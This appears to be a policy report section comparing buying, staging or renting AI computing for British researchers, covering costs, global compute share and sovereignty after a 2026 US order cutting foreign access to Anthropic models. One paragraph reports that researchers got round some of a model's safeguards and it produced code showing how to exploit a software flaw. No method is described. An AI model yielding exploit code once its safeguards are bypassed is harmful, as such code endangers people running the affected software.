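If the government buys in stages, researchers would have received 55,000 fewer accelerator-years by the end of 2029 than if it had bought everything now. That is as much as Isambard-AI could supply in ten years. Buying in stages overtakes buying now in about May 2031 and finishes far ahead.

That comparison overstates the benefit of buying now, because the government has no building ready for 27,000 accelerators. If a machine bought today took two years to open, about as long as Bristol's did, it would deliver 27,000 accelerator-years by the end of 2029, almost the same as the staged option. Most of the lead time therefore comes from having no site, and the government would face it whichever year's chips it chose.

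### Which assumptions change the ranking

The future price of rented computing matters most. These totals run to the end of 2034:

| Assumption changed | Buy now | Buy in stages | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 135,000 | 340,000 | 62,000 |
| Computing per pound rises by only 6 per cent a year | 135,000 | 155,000 | 62,000 |
| Hardware lasts three years | 81,000 | 204,000 | 62,000 |
| Rent is $5.97 an hour | 135,000 | 340,000 | 29,000 |
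| Rent falls by 31 per cent a year | 135,000 | 340,000 | 322,000 |

In the last row, rental prices fall as fast as the cost of computing on new chips. Renting then nearly matches buying in stages and delivers more than twice as much computing as buying now. Renting would overtake buying now if a dollar of rent bought only about 21 per cent more computing each year.

Rental prices have recently risen for all but the oldest chips. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that the median on-demand price of the newest chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the price of the generation that includes the H100 rose from $1.35 to $1.60. The rise for the newest chips overstates the increase in the price of computing, because they do more work per hour and the mix of products on offer changed. A shortage can also end well before 2034, so a government that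 signed an eight-year rental contract at today's prices would take a large risk.

How soon the staged option catches up depends on how much chips improve each year. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar improved by only 6 per cent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to dominate the market. At 6 per cent a year, buying now would stay ahead until early 2034. Even at 36 per cent, the low end of Epoch AI's range, the staged option would move slightly ahead by the end of 2031.

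A rack of 72 Blackwell chips costs about $5 million, and one buyer expects to pay about $7 million for a rack of the next generation, Vera Rubin, according to 潘's *AI算力成本节节攀升，GPU价格"像石油一样"随供需起伏*, a Chinese article based on reporting by The Information. If the newer rack arrives a year after the older one, it has to do twice the work to keep performance per dollar improving by 45 per cent a year. Memory is one reason for the higher prices. Its share of the cost of AI chip components rose from 52 per cent in early 2024 to 63 per cent by spring 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

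A shorter hardware life reduces the output of both purchases by the same proportion, so it does not change their ranking, but it makes ownership much more expensive. In Epoch AI's model of a large American data centre, owning and running a megawatt of computers costs $8.5 million a year. This rises to about $13 million if the equipment lasts only three years and falls to $7 million if it lasts seven.

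British running costs work out at about $4.4 million per megawatt a year, nearly five times the $0.9 million that Epoch AI gives for a gigawatt site in the United States. More expensive electricity, user support and the small size of British machines probably account for much of the difference. Even at the British figure, an accelerator bought today costs $1.27 an hour over five years, less than half the rental price. An owner pays whether or not anyone uses the machine, so renting becomes cheaper if the machine would be busy less than 46 per cent of the time. That is unlikely, because Isambard-AI is full.

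### More computing but a smaller share of the world's

Under the staged plan, Britain would have more computing power in 2030 than if it bought now, but a smaller share of the world total than the same money would buy today. World capacity is growing partly because chips are improving, but also because companies are spending far more on them each year, while the British budget is fixed.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth slowed to 2.6-fold in the latest year. A fixed budget buys 1.45 times as much computing after a year, so if world capacity keeps growing at the latest rate, the share of it that the budget can buy falls by 44 per cent for each year the government waits.

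The world had about 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If that total grew 2.6-fold in 2026, it would reach 39 million by the end of the year, and a purchase of 27,000 would be 0.07 per cent of it. If the total then doubled every year, it would exceed 300 million by the start of 2030, and the staged machine's 68,000 would be 0.02 per cent. If it instead kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the staged machine's share would be 0.01 per cent.

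The larger share gained by buying now would not last. By 2030 the 27,000 older accelerators would make up less than 0.01 per cent of the world's capacity. To keep its share, Britain would have to increase its spending every year at the same rate as the rest of the world. Other countries have the same problem, apart from the United States and China, which have received 72 per cent and about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

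### What a delay costs in different kinds of research

Waiting a year makes sense if an hour of computing next year will be worth at least 69 per cent of an hour today, because the same money will buy 1.45 times as many hours. For a three-year wait, from January 2027 to January 2030, the threshold is 33 per cent. A hospital team that wants to process an archive of old scans could reasonably wait, but a team that studies the weaknesses of this year's AI models could not, because few people will still use those models in 2030.

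Progress in algorithms strengthens both sides of this argument. The cost of running AI at a given level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year, according to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog post about an analysis by Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI. At the lower rate, a task that needs 1,000 accelerators in January 2027 would need eight in January 2030. The figure is second-hand, and some of the fall comes from cheaper hardware rather than better algorithms. Still, it suggests that many of today's expensive tasks will be much cheaper by the time the full machine opens.

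But better algorithms also run on older machines. Isambard-AI benefits from them without new hardware, and accelerators bought today would too. A government that waits therefore gains only better chips, and its researchers lose three years of running better software on a machine it could have bought now.

For inference, chips may be improving faster than the rate used in the model. The 1.8-fold yearly gain in agent work per unit of computing comes from an Epoch AI index that also covers memory and the connections between chips. If that gain continued, the same money would buy about 2.6 times as much agent work each year as the year before, which would strengthen the case for buying inference hardware late.

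Delay matters more as researchers use AI more. Epoch AI found that 25 per cent of mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4 per cent in April, and that 6 per cent credited it with a substantial contribution. In biology, 17 per cent acknowledged using language models. At OpenAI, researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month by October. That growth cannot continue for long, since another 13 months of it would mean an 8,000-fold increase. Still, researchers' needs could change a great deal before even the first phase opens.

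A delay most harms researchers who train models from scratch, because few alternatives are large enough. Renting the computing for UCL's Celtic language models would cost about $1.4 million at $2.74 an hour. These researchers may also gain little from waiting, because the general-purpose part of the 2030 machine will probably be smaller than the 27,000 H100-equivalents that the whole budget would buy today.

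Researchers who adapt or examine an existing model often need only a few accelerators. The cheapest of the alignment experiments by Tice and colleagues needed about 40 GPU-hours, or $110 of rented time. A full Gateway award of 10,000 GPU-hours is worth about $27,000. A long wait for a grant or an award is a bigger problem for these researchers than the lack of a national machine.

A mathematician who uses a commercial model to look for a proof does not need to buy or rent accelerators. The 2030 machine's arrival date makes little difference to this kind of work unless the provider raises its prices or withdraws the model.

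### The case for renting

Renting lets the government start without a site, a grid connection or a commitment to a particular chip. By the end of 2029, renting would have given researchers almost as much computing as the staged purchase, and some of it a year earlier. If the government spent the whole rental budget in those three years, it could rent about 21,000 accelerators continuously, but would have nothing left for 2030.

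Renting also suits work that comes in bursts. A hyperscaler with enough free capacity could supply all the computing time in AIRR's largest year-long award in one week by running 8,300 accelerators at once. No British public machine could do that, because even Isambard-AI has fewer than 8,300. For a research question that will be out of date in months, finishing 51 weeks sooner may be worth a much higher price.

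The provider also carries the risk that its chips become obsolete. If a new type of model needs different hardware, a customer with a short contract can switch, while an owner has to use what it bought. This risk is especially important for the British plan, which relies heavily on specialised chips.

Flexible rental is expensive, though. Amazon, Google and Microsoft charged between $6.88 and $14.24 per GPU-hour on demand in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy. Its *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists Amazon's prepaid H100 blocks at $5.97. At that price, renting delivers only about a fifth as much computing as buying now. Large customers can negotiate discounts, but the three companies would have to cut their prices by more than half to match the model's $2.74.

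The price and supply of rented computing are also uncertain. Amazon raised the price of its prepaid blocks by about 20 per cent from July, and Nebius raised its on-demand prices by about 30 per cent in June, according to 潘. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares the search for a large rented cluster to buying drugs. A government could avoid sudden price rises by signing a long contract, but it would lose much of the freedom that makes renting attractive.

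Renting therefore works best as a way to cover demand until the new machine is ready, and to cover peaks in demand after that. The government's planned AIRR Cloud would do both.

### The case for owning, and the loss of access in June 2026

An owner of a busy machine pays less per hour than a renter and decides who uses it. The owner can keep patient data at a site it controls and give computing time to researchers whose work has no commercial value. Its staff also learn to run large AI systems. These are good reasons to own a machine even if every foreign supplier remains reliable.

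The temporary loss of Anthropic's two most powerful models in June 2026 added a concern about security. On 9 June, the company released Claude Fable 5, a general model, and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic cut off all users because it could not reliably check their nationality immediately. Its other models stayed available.

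Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. In one case, the model had written code showing how to exploit a software flaw. Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was and reported that several weaker models could produce the same demonstration. On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and British users regained Fable the next day, after almost 19 days without it.

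Britain could not obtain an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that Downing Street lobbied the White House, and that a source told the *Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of special treatment. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but this did not guarantee continued access.

The direct harm was limited, because researchers could switch to Anthropic's older models or to another company's. The legal precedent may matter more. The US Commerce Department had previously advised that using software remotely in the cloud was not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this order treated remote use of a model as an export. The law firm doubts that existing law clearly gives the department this power, and a customer has challenged the order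 in court. If the department's interpretation stands, future orders could cover other AI services that foreigners use over the internet.

Other restrictions followed. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that, at the US government's request, OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. That restriction lasted twelve days, according to Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (2026). In September, Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from the AI Security Institute (ITPro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Companies as well as governments can therefore restrict British access.

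In July, the House of Commons science committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies" for technology. Academics had briefed MPs on the same danger the day before the committee's report appeared, according to the University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* (2026). They argued that Britain hosts a lot of AI infrastructure but does not control enough of it.

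### How far a British site would protect researchers

The 2030 machine would not have kept Fable 5 available in June. Anthropic runs the model and does not release its weights, so Britain could not have run it on its own hardware. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* makes the same point about the committee's report, which focused more on access to models than on computing capacity.

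A machine in Britain would give more protection against other kinds of restriction:

| What the US restricts | A British-owned machine with American chips | Computing rented from an American company |
|---|---|---|
| One company's model, as in June 2026 | Keeps running, without that model | Keeps running, without that model |
| Foreign use of American clouds | Keeps running | May stop |
| Sales of new chips | Keeps running, but spares and upgrades become scarce | May continue on chips the provider already has |
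| Software updates and technical support | Keeps running, with more faults and security flaws over time | May stop |

An owner therefore has more time to respond to a cutoff than a cloud customer, who might have only hours if their account closed. If the United States stopped selling accelerators to Britain, those already in Bristol or at the new site could keep working for years, and engineers could take parts from broken nodes to repair others. The government could use that time to negotiate or find another supplier.

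The danger to the chips may also come with more warning. SC Media UK quotes Fiona Phillips, a partner at the law firm Marks & Clerk, as saying that chip controls generally set out the restrictions in advance, whereas the Anthropic order came with little notice. But American export rules can apply to goods after they leave the country. The June order covered exports, re-exports and transfers within another country, so a chip may still be subject to American law once it is in Britain.

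The 2030 machine needs a second delivery of chips about two years after the first, and a ban between the two could leave most of the site empty. A machine bought all at once would already have its chips. The British inference chips reduce this risk, though their makers will still rely on foreign factories.

Researchers who lose access to a commercial model can run an open-weight one on British hardware. On cybersecurity tasks, the best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI. That is close enough for much research, though the gap may differ in other fields. Nobody can withdraw a copy that a British laboratory has already downloaded, but Britain would still rely on foreign developers for the next version.

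A British model would remove that dependence. Hazell reports that Cosine, one of the start-ups Sovereign AI supports, is training a coding model called Lumen Sovereign for banks, defence companies and other organisations that cannot risk a foreign cut-off. Cosine aimed to deliver it in late 2026. Public computing makes such projects possible, but a competitive general-purpose model would need far more computing and money than most British start-ups can get.

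Alwin Magimay, head of AI at PA Consulting, says in SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* that an organisation using British hosting and open models can have "operational sovereignty", the ability to keep its systems working. But it lacks "strategic sovereignty", he says, if foreign companies still control the most capable models. The 2030 machine would improve operational sovereignty considerably but do much less for strategic sovereignty.

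### Whether the machine is too small to matter

American sites will remain a few hundred times larger than the planned UK supercomputer. If the purpose were to compete with OpenAI or Anthropic in training the largest models, £750 million would be far too little, and the government would do better to rent or negotiate access.

Most research does not need a machine of that size. One per cent of a machine with 60,000 H100-equivalents would supply about 5 million GPU-hours a year, if its chips could train models. That would be enough to train 260 models like those of Tice and colleagues. With that much computing time, they could have made their results more reliable by repeating their training runs many times, without needing a bigger model.

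The machine could also answer prompts for thousands of people. A tenth of it would produce about 4 million tokens a second, assuming 670 tokens a second per accelerator, as in the worked example of a model with 70 billion parameters. Shared among the 4,000 people who used Isambard-AI in its first year, that is 1,000 tokens a second each, continuously, which is more than most could use without running several AI agents.

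Hazell accepts that Britain cannot outspend Silicon Valley, but thinks its advantage lies in letting researchers and start-ups use machines they could not otherwise afford. A small public machine can support work that a company has little reason to fund, such as a language model for Cornish or an independent test of a commercial product.

The objection is stronger for research that depends on scale. A scientist cannot use a model with 7 billion parameters to find out whether a safety method still works in the largest models, and will need a company's cooperation whatever Britain builds. If AI agents come to do much of the research, laboratories with more computing power may also investigate far more ideas at once. The British machine would then still be useful, but its users would have to choose questions that the largest companies were not already pursuing.
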